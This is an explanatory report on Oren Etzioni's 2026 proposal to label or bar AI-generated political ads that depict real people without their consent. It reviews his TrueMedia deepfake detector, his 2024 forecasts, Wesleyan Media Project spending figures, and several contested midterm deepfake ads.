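# Oren Etzioni's Proposed Rule for AI Political Ads

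## What did Oren Etzioni propose, and what had he predicted?

On 25 October 2026, nine days before the US midterm elections, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used his column in GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, to propose a rule for political ads made with artificial intelligence. Under the rule, an ad that depicts a real person without that person's consent must either carry a plain-language label or not air. By then, American voters had for months been seeing ads that used generative AI, software that produces images, video and speech on request, to show candidates doing and saying things they never did or said.

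Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term and decide every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The sponsor of a political ad is whoever pays for it, which may be the candidate's own campaign, a party committee, or an outside group with no formal tie to either. Many of the largest outside groups are super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. A candidate who benefits from a super PAC's ad can therefore disown it, often truthfully.

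Sponsors buy ads on broadcast and cable television, streaming services and social media, where they can also post videos on their own accounts for free. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), AI-generated ads were flooding the airwaves and social media by September, and their sponsors included Ken Paxton, a Senate candidate in Texas. According to Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), an outside group in the same race, the Republican committee Citizens for Sanity, paid a six-figure sum for a campaign in which a synthetic version of the Democrat, James Talarico, sang a parody song.

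An AI-generated ad is a political ad made wholly or partly with generative AI, whether or not it shows a real person. A deepfake is realistic synthetic video, audio or imagery of a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Many AI-generated ads contain no deepfake, such as an ad that puts a slogan over a synthetic skyline. Etzioni's rule depends on the depicted person, meaning the real, identifiable person whose face, body or voice the ad imitates.

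### The wording of the rule

The summary published with the column puts the rule in a single sentence. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, begins with a condition, "If the person shown didn't agree," and attaches a consequence to it: the ad "gets a plain-language label or doesn't air." Written out as a conditional, with the subject of the column (AI-generated ads) filled in, it reads:

Oren Etzioni proposed that an AI-generated political ad depicting a real person without that person's consent should either carry a label or not air.

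The proposed rule would require a label only when both conditions hold. An ad with AI-made scenery and no real person in it needs no label. Neither does an ad in which a candidate has agreed to a synthetic version of himself, even if it shows him doing things he never did.

This makes the rule a consent trigger, which applies when the depicted person did not agree to the depiction. The main alternative is a deception trigger, which applies when an ad would mislead a reasonable viewer about what someone said or did. An ad can meet one test and not the other. If a campaign shows its opponent as a singing puppet with his own recognisable face, without his agreement, the consent trigger applies even though no sensible viewer would think the scene really happened. A synthetic video of a candidate addressing a huge rally that never took place would mislead people, but the consent trigger would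 not apply if he had approved it.

A rule that depends on consent is easier to apply than one that depends on whether a reasonable viewer would be misled. A signed release can settle whether someone agreed, while honest people can disagree about what is misleading. A consent rule also separates uses of AI that differ greatly in their stakes. Etzioni's rule would not cover an AI-generated jingle, whereas the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that a federal proposal for on-air announcements treated such a jingle the same way as a deepfake of an opposing candidate.

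The consequence also has two parts, labeling the ad or keeping it off the air. A label is a notice within an ad telling viewers that what they see or hear was made or altered with AI. Requiring one is a compelled disclosure, a legal duty on a speaker to include stated information. Keeping the ad off the air is a ban on the speech. The rule's effect depends heavily on who chooses between the two. If the sponsor chooses, it can run any deepfake as long as it adds a label, and the ban is only a penalty for refusing. If the depicted person or the television station chooses, that person or station has something closer to a veto.

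The one-sentence version does not settle that question. It also leaves these open:

- whether the rule is meant as a statute, a regulation, or a standard that broadcasters and platforms would adopt for themselves, and who would enforce it;
- what counts as agreement, and whether anyone could give it on behalf of a dead person;
- whether "the person shown" includes someone whose voice alone the ad imitates;
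- whether "air" covers a video that a campaign posts on social media without buying any airtime;
- whether satire gets an exemption;
- how large the label must be, how long it must stay on screen, and what it must tell the viewer.

Read literally, the sentence would cover even ordinary attack ads, since politicians seldom agree to their opponents' use of unflattering real footage. The column's subject makes clear that Etzioni means AI-generated depictions, but a legislator would still have to write that limit into the law.

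The phrase "plain-language" is also a difficulty because some of the ads already had a notice in plain words. The Express Tribune (2026) described a realistic campaign deepfake from early in the year that had "AI-generated" in easy-to-miss type in the lower right-hand corner. The montage of four ads that illustrates Etzioni's column has a circle drawn around one such notice, which suggests that his complaint is about size and prominence more than wording. Other ads had no notice, so even a minimal label would be a change for them. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the many undisclosed uses of AI to a patchwork of state laws.

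Etzioni made several factual claims alongside the rule. His column's headline puts spending on AI-generated midterm ads at $137 million and says most voters can't spot the fakes. The summary says that the AI political ads he had predicted have arrived, and that they come from American campaigns, not foreign operatives.

### Etzioni and TrueMedia.org

Etzioni is a professor emeritus at the University of Washington and a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. The university's Allen School profile, *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*, credits him with pioneering work on meta-search (sending one query to several search engines at once), machine reading and the automatic extraction of facts from text. He has been building AI systems since the late 1980s, according to GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI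 boom*. He has also founded and sold several companies, including Farecast, which Microsoft bought, and Decide, which eBay bought. GeekWire, which has published his views, has had a financial tie to him. In early 2024 it disclosed that he and his family were paying for a climate journalism internship there.

Etzioni's interest in election fakes came late. In an interview edited for the University of Washington (Price, 2024, *Q&A*), he traced it to a small meeting of AI experts with President Biden in 2023. He left worried that people could no longer tell real media from fake, and that social networks would spread the fakes faster than anyone could correct them. About two billion people were due to vote in 2024, many of them in close elections.

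Etzioni launched TrueMedia.org, a nonpartisan nonprofit, in January 2024 to use AI to detect AI-generated content. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, funded it through his foundation, Camp.org, and GeekWire called it a multimillion-dollar project. Journalists and fact-checkers got access to the detector in April 2024, and the general public got access in September, about two months before the presidential election.

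A user with a suspicious video pasted a link to the post or uploaded the file. TrueMedia ran it through several classifiers, programs that each examine one kind of evidence and label the video fake or genuine. It then combined the results, a machine-learning approach that Etzioni called an ensemble in *More political deepfakes exist than you think, according to this AI expert*. Some classifiers were TrueMedia's own, and others belonged to partners such as Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity. The user received one overall probability, according to GeekWire's *With elections looming, TrueMedia releases AI deepfake detector for journalists and fact-checkers*. The process took a minute or two, and human analysts verified results.

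Accounts differ on how many detectors TrueMedia used. Its page *How it works* advertised "dozens of AI detectors". *DeepFake-O-Meter v2.0* (2024), which introduced a rival platform at the University at Buffalo, counted eight for images, five for video and three for audio in April 2024. TrueMedia would have checked any single file only with the detectors suited to its medium.

Pooling helps because different classifiers make different mistakes. If three classifiers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). Real classifiers' errors are less independent. If a new video generator leaves none of the traces they were trained to detect, they can all miss its videos, and voting then doesn't improve accuracy.

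Etzioni put the system's accuracy at over 90 per cent and acknowledged that this left many errors. In a radio interview with Marketplace, he described the figure as the rate at which the tool caught deepfakes found "in the wild", meaning fakes that users and journalists had come across on social media. That rate does not measure how often the tool flags genuine footage, which can be the more serious mistake for a newsroom. Suppose one upload in ten is fake, and the detector judges nine in ten of each kind correctly. Out of 1,000 uploads, it flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 90 of the 900 genuine items, so half of the items it flags are genuine.

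The TrueMedia team later published its collection of 2024 fakes as a test set for other researchers, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025). Open-source detectors had done well on older laboratory test sets, but on this one their scores on a standard measure of telling fake from real fell by about half for video and almost as much for audio and images. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones but worse than trained human analysts.

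The project ended soon after the election it was built for. In January 2025 Etzioni told GeekWire that the service was expensive to run and that turning it into a business would not have fitted its charter (*TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector*). He had always thought of it as a 2024 project. According to the closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), the service had analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips in less than a year. On 27 January, almost three weeks after the notice, the group published its detection models and website code under a licence that permits commercial use (*Open source release*, 2025). Georgetown University has since revived the project at its McCourt School of Public Policy, where TrueMedia continues with support from Camp.org. GeekWire reported that Etzioni,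 who had meanwhile helped launch the AI startup Vercept, agreed to serve as an informal adviser.

The October 2026 rule relies on disclosure by sponsors instead of detection. A sponsor already knows how its ad was made and whether the person depicted agreed, so to comply with a labelling duty it only has to disclose what it knows, whereas a detector has to work out from the pixels whether a stranger's video is synthetic. Detection would be needed only if a sponsor lied.

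### The forecasts and the record of 2024

Etzioni first warned publicly about AI forgery in a March 2019 article for *Harvard Business Review*. In its opening, reprinted in HSToday's *How Will We Prevent AI-Based Forgery?*, he wrote that AI was "poised to make high-fidelity forgery inexpensive and automated", with potentially disastrous consequences for democracy. He was responding to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had announced the month before and had at first held back for fear of misuse. He also worried about forged pictures, audio recordings, video and online identities. He still stands by the article, and cited it as an early warning in an earlier *Etzioni on AI* column in the summer of 2026 (Etzioni, 2026). He was right about the technology, but he gave no date or measure of harm, so no single election could have proved the warning wrong.

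His forecast for 2024 was much easier to test. When TrueMedia launched, *Announcing TrueMedia.org* (2024) predicted "a tsunami of disinformation" in that year's elections, a phrase that SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on 31 January. The reasoning was that convincing forgery had once required the budget of a state, but generative AI had made it cheap enough for anyone. Distribution was cheap too, since half of American adults got news from social media at least sometimes. In a narrowly divided country, a few malicious people might therefore do what had previously taken an intelligence service. Etzioni called this "disinformation terrorism".

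One incident seemed to confirm his prediction at once. Shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated phone calls that imitated Biden's voice and told them to save their votes for November. The Federal Communications Commission traced the calls to Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, and fined him $6 million. According to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), the calls and the other fakes voters came across in 2024 had limited impact.

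Etzioni reached much the same verdict about the year as a whole. "There wasn't the tsunami of disinformation that we were worried about," he told GeekWire in January 2025. He said there had been plenty of deepfakes, though not quite at the level he had expected, and acknowledged that he had been wrong. He did not explain why, but he cautioned that society remained unprepared for a large, concerted attack with generative AI, and that the absence of one in 2024 did not prove it would never come. That is a fair point, but it turns his forecast for 2024 back into one with no date.

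The most careful count of the 2024 fakes supports the same conclusion. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in December 2024. They examined every case in the magazine *WIRED*'s database of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. For each case, they asked what the AI had been used for and what the same content would have cost without it.

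Half of the cases, 39 of 78, showed no intent to deceive. Some were campaign materials that openly used AI. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis told supporters he was addressing them with a clone of it. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a hired video editor, image editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cited a tally by the News Literacy Project, an education nonprofit, that found "cheap fakes" about seven times as often as AI-generated content. Cheap fakes mislead by ordinary means such as a false caption, a selective cut or a slowed-down clip. They concluded that demand does more than supply to sustain political misinformation, because people accept and share what fits their existing views, almost regardless of the quality of the forgery.

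The study relies on a database of known cases, so it may have missed fakes that were very successful or that stayed inside private message groups. It separates deceptive from harmless uses by the maker's apparent intent, which does not measure the effect on viewers. It also compares costs for single items, but a few hundred dollars per video is a small expense for one video and a serious obstacle to making a thousand. Etzioni had been worried about fakes in large numbers, though these did not appear.

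His later rule would not require a label on misleading edits of real footage (cheap fakes) if it covers only AI-generated ads, although such edits were a more common way to deceive than AI in 2024.

Convincing fakes also did damage in 2024 simply because people knew they existed, which made it possible to dismiss genuine footage as fake. EPIC credits the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron with the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage gained this way. The best-known case from the campaign was Donald Trump's false claim that the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted that it did not quite fit the pattern, because Trump was denying evidence of his opponent's popularity rather than escaping blame for something he had done. It is unclear whether a labelling rule would help with this problem. Reliable labels might make unlabelled footage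 easier to trust, or they might remind viewers how easily anyone can fake a video.

According to The American Prospect, 2024 was quiet partly because campaign operatives feared a public backlash, whether they used the unfamiliar tools openly or were caught using them in secret. AI-generated images and video were also easier to spot, with signs such as extra fingers and short clips shot from a single angle. Neither restraint lasted long. The tools improved, and by June 2026 the Washington Examiner was describing AI as a regular feature of attack ads, which often showed opponents doing or saying something embarrassing.

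What happened in 2026 only partly matched Etzioni's forecast. He was right that forgery would become cheap and convincing, and that its use would spread well beyond foreign governments. But in 2024 he predicted a flood of viral posts from people who would be hard to trace, while in 2026 he was writing about advertisements, whose sponsors have bank accounts and are usually named on screen. A rule about consent and labels can bind such sponsors. It would have done little about the New Hampshire robocall, whose maker had good reason to keep quiet and which never "aired" in the ordinary sense. The case for the rule therefore rests heavily on the claim that American campaigns, not foreign operatives, are behind the ads.

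## Who paid for AI-generated ads in 2026, and how much?

The AI-generated ads that researchers counted in the 2026 midterms came from American candidates, party committees and outside groups, most of them Republican. This supports Etzioni's claim about who was behind the ads, but it is much weaker evidence about foreign operatives, who work largely through unpaid posts and planted articles that a count of paid ads would not include.

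Most of the figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University directed by the political scientists Erika Franklin Fowler, Michael Franz and Travis Ridout. The $137 million in the headline of Etzioni's column comes from the project's 15 October release, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and covers ads up to 11 October.

### How the project counts AI-generated ads

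The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes how the project finds AI-generated ads. The team follows news reports about them and searches for ads that carry a label, which the project calls a disclaimer. Its coders, who watch and classify political ads, also flag visuals that look synthetic, and the team then tries to confirm that they are. AdImpact, a company that tracks political advertising, identifies some AI-generated ads too.

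The project counts an ad if its makers used AI to generate or enhance any part of it. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports uses ranging from a stand-in for stock footage, such as a handshake, to a candidate's likeness. The project adds up AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent on these ads, so the total includes all the estimated spending on an ad even if only a two-second handshake in it is synthetic.

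Most of that money went toward running the ads on broadcast television, streaming services and websites, not to AI companies. Running an ad costs the same however the sponsor made the video. Production may have cost less than usual. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans told the outlet in the spring that AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials.

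The project says its totals are underestimates, mainly because no federal rule requires sponsors to disclose their use of AI, and a synthetic crowd or street scene can pass for ordinary footage. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), the first release in the series, from May, Franz said the team could catch obvious deepfakes but missed subtler uses. His example of an obvious deepfake showed a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

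The list is therefore unrepresentative as well as incomplete. Reporters and coders are more likely to notice a deepfake of a well-known politician than a synthetic sunset, so deepfakes probably make up a larger share of the list than of AI-generated ads in general. Labelled ads are also easier to find than unlabelled ones. A coder could mistake real footage for AI, and the project did not explain in September how it confirms a suspicion, but the list almost certainly misses more ads than it wrongly includes.

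### From $20 million to $187 million

The project published three counts before the election. The averages below are its spending totals divided by its numbers of ads.

| Release | Ads | Estimated spending | Average per ad | Republican share of ads | Republican share of spending | Ads with no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 | 70% | not given | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | $488,000 | 80% | 83% | 69% |
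| 15 October | 220 | $137 million | $623,000 | 81% | 88% | 73% |

As the election approached, the number of AI-generated ads rose by 34 per cent and spending on them by 71 per cent between the September and October counts. The extra $57 million averages about $1 million for each of the 56 added ads, but some of it presumably paid for further airings of ads already on the list. Spending per ad must also have varied widely, from ads that ran for weeks across a large state to ads that barely ran at all.

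Some of the growth since May reflects better counting. The coders had only just started looking for AI when the first release came out, so by September the project may have found ads it had missed in the spring. But there was also a real increase, as 20 of the 33 ads in the May count had first appeared in April or later.

After the election, Deck (2026) reported a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. His item for the journalism site Nieman Lab cites Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, but does not identify who produced the figure. In late November, the newest release on the Wesleyan Media Project's running list, *2026 elections* (2026), was from 30 October and dealt with government ethics. If the $187 million continues the same series, spending grew by $50 million, or 36 per cent, after 11 October.

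The $187 million total probably does continue the series, judging by Deck's comparison with 2024. He puts the new total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that sponsors spent no more than about $62,000 on AI-generated ads in that cycle ($187 million ÷ 3,000). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the Wesleyan project's own figure for 2024 as less than $50,000. The new total is 3,740 times $50,000, which also fits "more than 3,000".

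The multiple is so large because the project found so little spending on AI-generated ads in 2024. About 12 times as much was spent on the average ad in the October count as on all the AI-generated ads the project found in 2024. The 2024 figure may be too low, because the project called its tracking of AI a new line of analysis in May 2026 and may have searched less thoroughly before then. But even if it missed nine-tenths of the spending in 2024, the total for that year would be only $500,000.

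AI-generated ads remained a small part of political advertising. By May they accounted for about 1 per cent of the nearly $2 billion sponsors had spent on congressional and governors' races. By late October ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), and $137 million is about 2 per cent of that. In the two weeks to 25 October, sponsors spent more than the full $187 million on the Ohio and Texas Senate races alone. The project misses many uses of AI, so the true share was higher than 2 per cent, but nobody has a good estimate of how much higher.

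### Which Americans paid

Republican sponsors accounted for 81 per cent of the ads in the October count and 88 per cent of the spending. Democratic sponsors accounted for 12 per cent of the ads, up from 11 per cent in September, when they accounted for 14 per cent of the spending. The rest came from independent candidates and groups running issue ads.

The Republican share of ads barely changed between September and October, but the Republican share of spending grew. Calculated from the percentages and totals, Republican sponsors' spending rose from about $66 million to about $121 million, while all other sponsors' spending rose from about $14 million to about $16 million. Republicans accounted for more than nine-tenths of the increase.

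Deck reports that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, but this figure is probably a share of spending. The Republican share of spending would have had to rise only slightly, from 88 per cent, to reach it. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81 per cent in the October count to 90 per cent, Republican sponsors would have had to add about 200 ads in the last weeks of the campaign while nobody else added any.

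Neither share measures how often viewers saw the ads. Ridout pointed out in the October release that Republicans were relying more than Democrats on outside groups, and so were paying more per ad. In the two weeks to 11 October, Republican Senate candidates benefited from 36 per cent more ad spending of all kinds than Democrats but only 20 per cent more spots on broadcast television. If Republicans also paid more per AI-generated ad, the 88 per cent overstates their share of what viewers saw.

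The gap between the parties might partly come from how the project finds ads. If Democrats used AI mainly for background scenery and Republicans for deepfakes of their opponents, the count would catch far more of the Republican ads. But other evidence suggests that Republicans used AI more. Greenwood cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI daily. Ridout told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to respond neutrally or favourably to AI-generated ads because leaders such as Donald Trump had backed the industry's expansion. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's routine use of AI imagery had made such images seem normal.

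It is unclear whether the money helped. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often deepfaked that year, won the Texas Senate race. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists, after heavy losses across the country, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

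The word "campaigns" in Etzioni's claim is more open to question than the word "American". *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) also attributes most of the ads to Republican campaigns, but a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) refers to Republican campaigns or political action committees aligned with the party. The Times description is closer to the project's own method, which in September put Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups into a single category.

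Candidates, party committees and outside groups all used AI in their ads. Mike Collins released a deepfake of his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, as early as November 2025. The National Republican Senatorial Committee paid for the Talarico deepfake with the easy-to-miss label that The Express Tribune described. Citizens for Sanity, an outside group, also used AI. It is less clear how the $137 million divides among the three kinds of sponsor.

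In the two weeks to 11 October, outside groups paid for 82 per cent of political ads, whether or not they used AI, in Ohio's Senate race and 77 per cent in Texas's. The Republican candidate in Ohio spent about $10,000 of his campaign's money, in a race that cost $100 million over the fortnight. If AI-generated ads followed the same pattern, outside groups paid for most of them, and a labelling rule that applied only to candidates would not cover most of the spending.

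A sponsor's name also does not always reveal where its money came from, because some American political nonprofits can keep their donors secret. The count shows that American organisations bought the ads, but it doesn't quite show that all the money was American.

### Ads without a label

By October, 73 per cent of the ads on the project's list had no label, up from 52 per cent in May. Part of that rise may have come from how the project found ads. In the spring it relied more on news reports and on the labels themselves, which would have favoured labelled ads. Labelled ads are still easier to find, so the true share without a label is probably higher than 73 per cent.

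In September, sponsors also spent more on the average unlabelled ad (about $550,000) than on the average labelled one (about $350,000). Unlabelled ads made up 69 per cent of the ads but 78 per cent of the spending. The project's figures do not show why, but sponsors may have avoided labels on the ads they cared about most, or the best-funded races may have been in states that did not require labels.

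These percentages describe AI-generated ads in general, so they are not the share of deepfakes that ran without a label.

### Why $137 million overstates the rule's reach

Etzioni's rule would cover less than the $137 million in his headline, because the project's list includes ads that imitate nobody and would include an ad whose subject had agreed to be depicted. For example, the total includes the whole budget of an ad with a synthetic handshake, even though the rule would not require a label on it. The published totals do not separate such ads from deepfakes, so they do not show exactly how much spending the rule would have affected.

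The total also leaves out videos that candidates post on social media for free, which the rule might or might not cover. Ken Paxton, whose AI-generated version of Talarico drew national coverage from Axios and others, posted such an ad on his X account. His campaign spent almost nothing on advertising between 8 and 27 September, though it coordinated about $800,000 of spending with the Republican Party in that period. Videos like his can reach a large audience while adding little or nothing to a spending total.

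### Foreign operations and unpaid posts

Free distribution matters even more for foreign influence operations. An operative who buys an ad leaves a record of payment and has to name a sponsor to the station or platform, while one who posts from a fake account avoids both. The Wesleyan project also has no category for foreign sponsors. If a foreign government bought ads through an American front group, the project would list the ads under a party or as issue ads unless somebody exposed the group. The absence of foreign sponsors from the list is therefore not evidence that foreign operatives were inactive in 2026.

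In 2024, American intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign influence operations that were experimenting with AI, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). On 8 October 2026, less than four weeks before the midterms, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI banned their accounts.

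The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reported that the Iranian operatives invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. They posted more after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026. Small and medium-sized news outlets around the world published the articles, apparently believing them genuine. The operation also posted comments in bulk.

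The Russian operation mostly had other targets. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operatives set up a fake research centre in Latin America, chiefly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents, but much of what the centre published was original work by local researchers who did not know they were working for Russians. The operatives seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

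These accounts describe planted articles, comments and forged documents, but don't mention paid American campaign ads. They fit Etzioni's claim about the ads, though they also show how foreign operatives can reach an audience without buying any. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts.

OpenAI's findings cover only its own products, such as ChatGPT, so it would miss an operation that ran a freely available model on its own computers. Commercial safeguards are also uneven. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, described tests that he and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and October. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but some would still produce fake election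 images, and a foreign operative could use the same tools as an American consultant.

A labelling rule for ads would do as little about these operations as about the New Hampshire robocall.

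## Which ads would the rule reach?

Etzioni's rule would require a label on all four ads pictured with his column, because none of the people they imitate appears to have consented. Other ads from the same period are harder cases for a rule based on consent. The rule would require labels on cartoons that fool nobody, but not on a candidate's ad that adds a synthetic crowd to her own rally.

### The four ads in the column

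The montage above Etzioni's column shows one frame from each of four ads. James Talarico appears with a small "AI Generated" label, Mike Mazzei hugs Hillary Clinton, Peggy Flanagan stands in front of a pile of money, and Kathy Hochul walks beside Zohran Mamdani. Two of the ads come from primaries, where the sponsor was attacking a candidate from the party it hoped would win in November.

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, released the Talarico ad online on 11 March 2026, the same day the Washington Examiner published *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). In the 85-second ad, a synthetic Talarico talks to the camera for more than a minute. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that the synthetic Talarico reads excerpts from real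 posts, most of them from 2021 and one from 2013. Common Dreams confirmed that the real Talarico had called God "nonbinary" and had described radicalized white men as the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. But the synthetic Talarico also admires the posts as he reads them, with remarks such as "I love this one too", and there is no evidence that the real Talarico ever said anything similar.

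A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the words were Talarico's own and that the committee had only visualised them. The source had no comment on the added remarks. The committee's communications director said in a statement to Reuters, carried by The Express Tribune, that Democrats were panicking at Talarico's "own words".

The Mazzei ad, a 15-second spot from the state political action committee Make Oklahoma Great Again, began running in mid-May, before the Republican primary for governor. The Oklahoma City television station KFOR investigated it in a report excerpted in Muskogee Politico's *KFOR digs into PAC running AI-generated anti-Mazzei ad, finds deep Drummond ties* (2026). The ad seems to show footage of Mazzei and Clinton in the Oval Office, ending in a warm embrace. A narrator accuses Mazzei of voting to replace the Electoral College with a national popular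 vote and calls him a "Clinton lover, Trump hater". A viewer could check the claim about the vote against the legislature's records, but the meeting is invented. Tulsa Flyer describes an earlier scene in which Clinton stands on a stage while Donald Trump pouts at a banquet table, so the ad imitates at least three real people. The ad had no AI label, and Gaylord News noted that Oklahoma does not require one.

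The group's public defence was about money, not the images. KFOR linked the group to an executive at the consulting firm that ran the campaign of Mazzei's rival, Gentner Drummond. The group and Drummond's campaign both denied coordinating. The campaign also pledged not to knowingly produce or distribute deceptive AI-generated content, and called on outside groups to reject it too. *Trump-endorsed Mike Mazzei wins GOP nomination for Oklahoma governor* (Hanna, 2026) reported that the group spent $3.8 million against Mazzei in the second quarter, but that he narrowly won the nomination in August.

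North Star Dawn, a super PAC that supported Representative Angie Craig, paid for the ad against Flanagan, Minnesota's lieutenant governor and Craig's rival for the Democratic Senate nomination. According to the Miami Herald's *The DFL backed Flanagan for Senate, but the money's on Craig*, the ad started airing in late May, as Flanagan won her party's endorsement, and accused her of raising money from corporate special interests. The accusation had some basis. Flanagan had pledged to take no money from corporate political committees, but a group aligned with the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association, which she had chaired, committed $2 million to ads supporting her.

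The disputed image shows Flanagan holding out her hand in front of a pile of money. The political analyst Blois Olson said the ad's makers had animated a picture from Flanagan's own campaign (Selvig, 2026, *Flanagan criticizes attack ad which claims include an AI deepfake*). The super PAC's spokesman called her complaint baseless and said the group would keep following every federal and state law (CBS News, *Peggy Flanagan slams ad for using "AI deepfake"*). Local coverage does not mention a label. Flanagan won the primary on 11 August (KROC-AM, 2026, *Flanagan Declared Winner of MN Senate Primary*).

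Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, posted the video of his opponent, Governor Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Mamdani, in about August. 404 Media's *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video* compares it to a commercial for prescription medicine. The video shows the governor and the mayor gardening together and riding bicycles, which never happened, and a voiceover calls Hochul "the political delusion pill for New Yorkers". Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that small text names Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor throughout the 43 seconds, but nothing mentions AI. Blakeman defended the video as satire, which New York exempts from its labelling law. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint about his AI ads.

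### Four possible triggers

Besides consent and deception, a labelling rule could use an AI-use trigger, which covers any ad made wholly or partly with generative AI, or an intent trigger, which covers any ad whose sponsor means to harm a candidate. The table applies all four triggers to the pictured ads.

| Ad | Any use of AI | Deception | Intent to harm | Lack of consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
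| Talarico reading his posts | Yes | Disputed, probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mazzei hugging Clinton | Yes | Disputed, probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flanagan and the cash | Disputed, probably yes | Disputed, probably no | Yes | Yes |
| Hochul and Mamdani walking | Yes | Disputed, probably no | Yes | Yes |

The NRSC defends the Talarico ad by arguing that quoting someone accurately cannot be deceptive. That argument doesn't cover the invented remarks, which make him seem delighted in 2026 with things he wrote years earlier. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Dale that even real posts affect viewers differently when they see the candidate read them, and that the result could reasonably count as deceptive. The label weakens this objection only for viewers who notice it.

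The sponsor of the Mazzei ad could argue that the Oval Office scene is a fantasy, since Clinton never became president and the narrator is describing what would have happened if Mazzei had got his way. But a viewer who knows that Clinton lost in 2016 could still believe that she and Mazzei once met and hugged, and nothing in the ad corrects that impression.

Few viewers would conclude that Flanagan had really posed with a heap of cash. Olson pointed out that campaigns have used caricatures and manipulated images for decades, though he found this ad hard to classify. He told FOX 9, in *New era of AI in political ads raises concerns over deepfakes*, that he had watched it 15 to 20 times and that most of it was a very traditional attack. A television station has much less time to classify an ad before deciding whether to run it.

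Another Minnesota case shows how much a deception trigger depends on image quality. In April, a campaign text message attacked Adam Schwarze, a Republican Senate candidate, with an AI image of him beside Nikki Haley, a former ambassador to the United Nations. According to FOX 9's *AI campaign text sparks deepfake law questions in Minnesota* (2026), legislators who had worked on the state's deepfake law considered the image too cartoonish to violate it. The Mazzei ad similarly pairs a Republican with someone his voters may dislike, but its footage looks real. A better image generator would have made the Schwarze image violate the law without changing its message.

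The Hochul video is an obvious spoof by the time the pill appears, but Goldin writes that it looks at first like a typical campaign ad. Someone who scrolls past after five seconds has seen only a friendly walk. Whether the video is deceptive therefore depends on how much of it a reasonable viewer is assumed to watch.

The dispute over whether the Flanagan ad used AI also matters for Etzioni's rule, which covers only AI-generated ads. Olson suggested that the complaint relied as much on fear of AI as on any actual use of it. If the makers animated the photo with ordinary software, the rule would not apply, even though the ad would look the same. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have avoided this problem. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), it would have required disclosure in ads that substantially alter real images as well as in ads that use AI.

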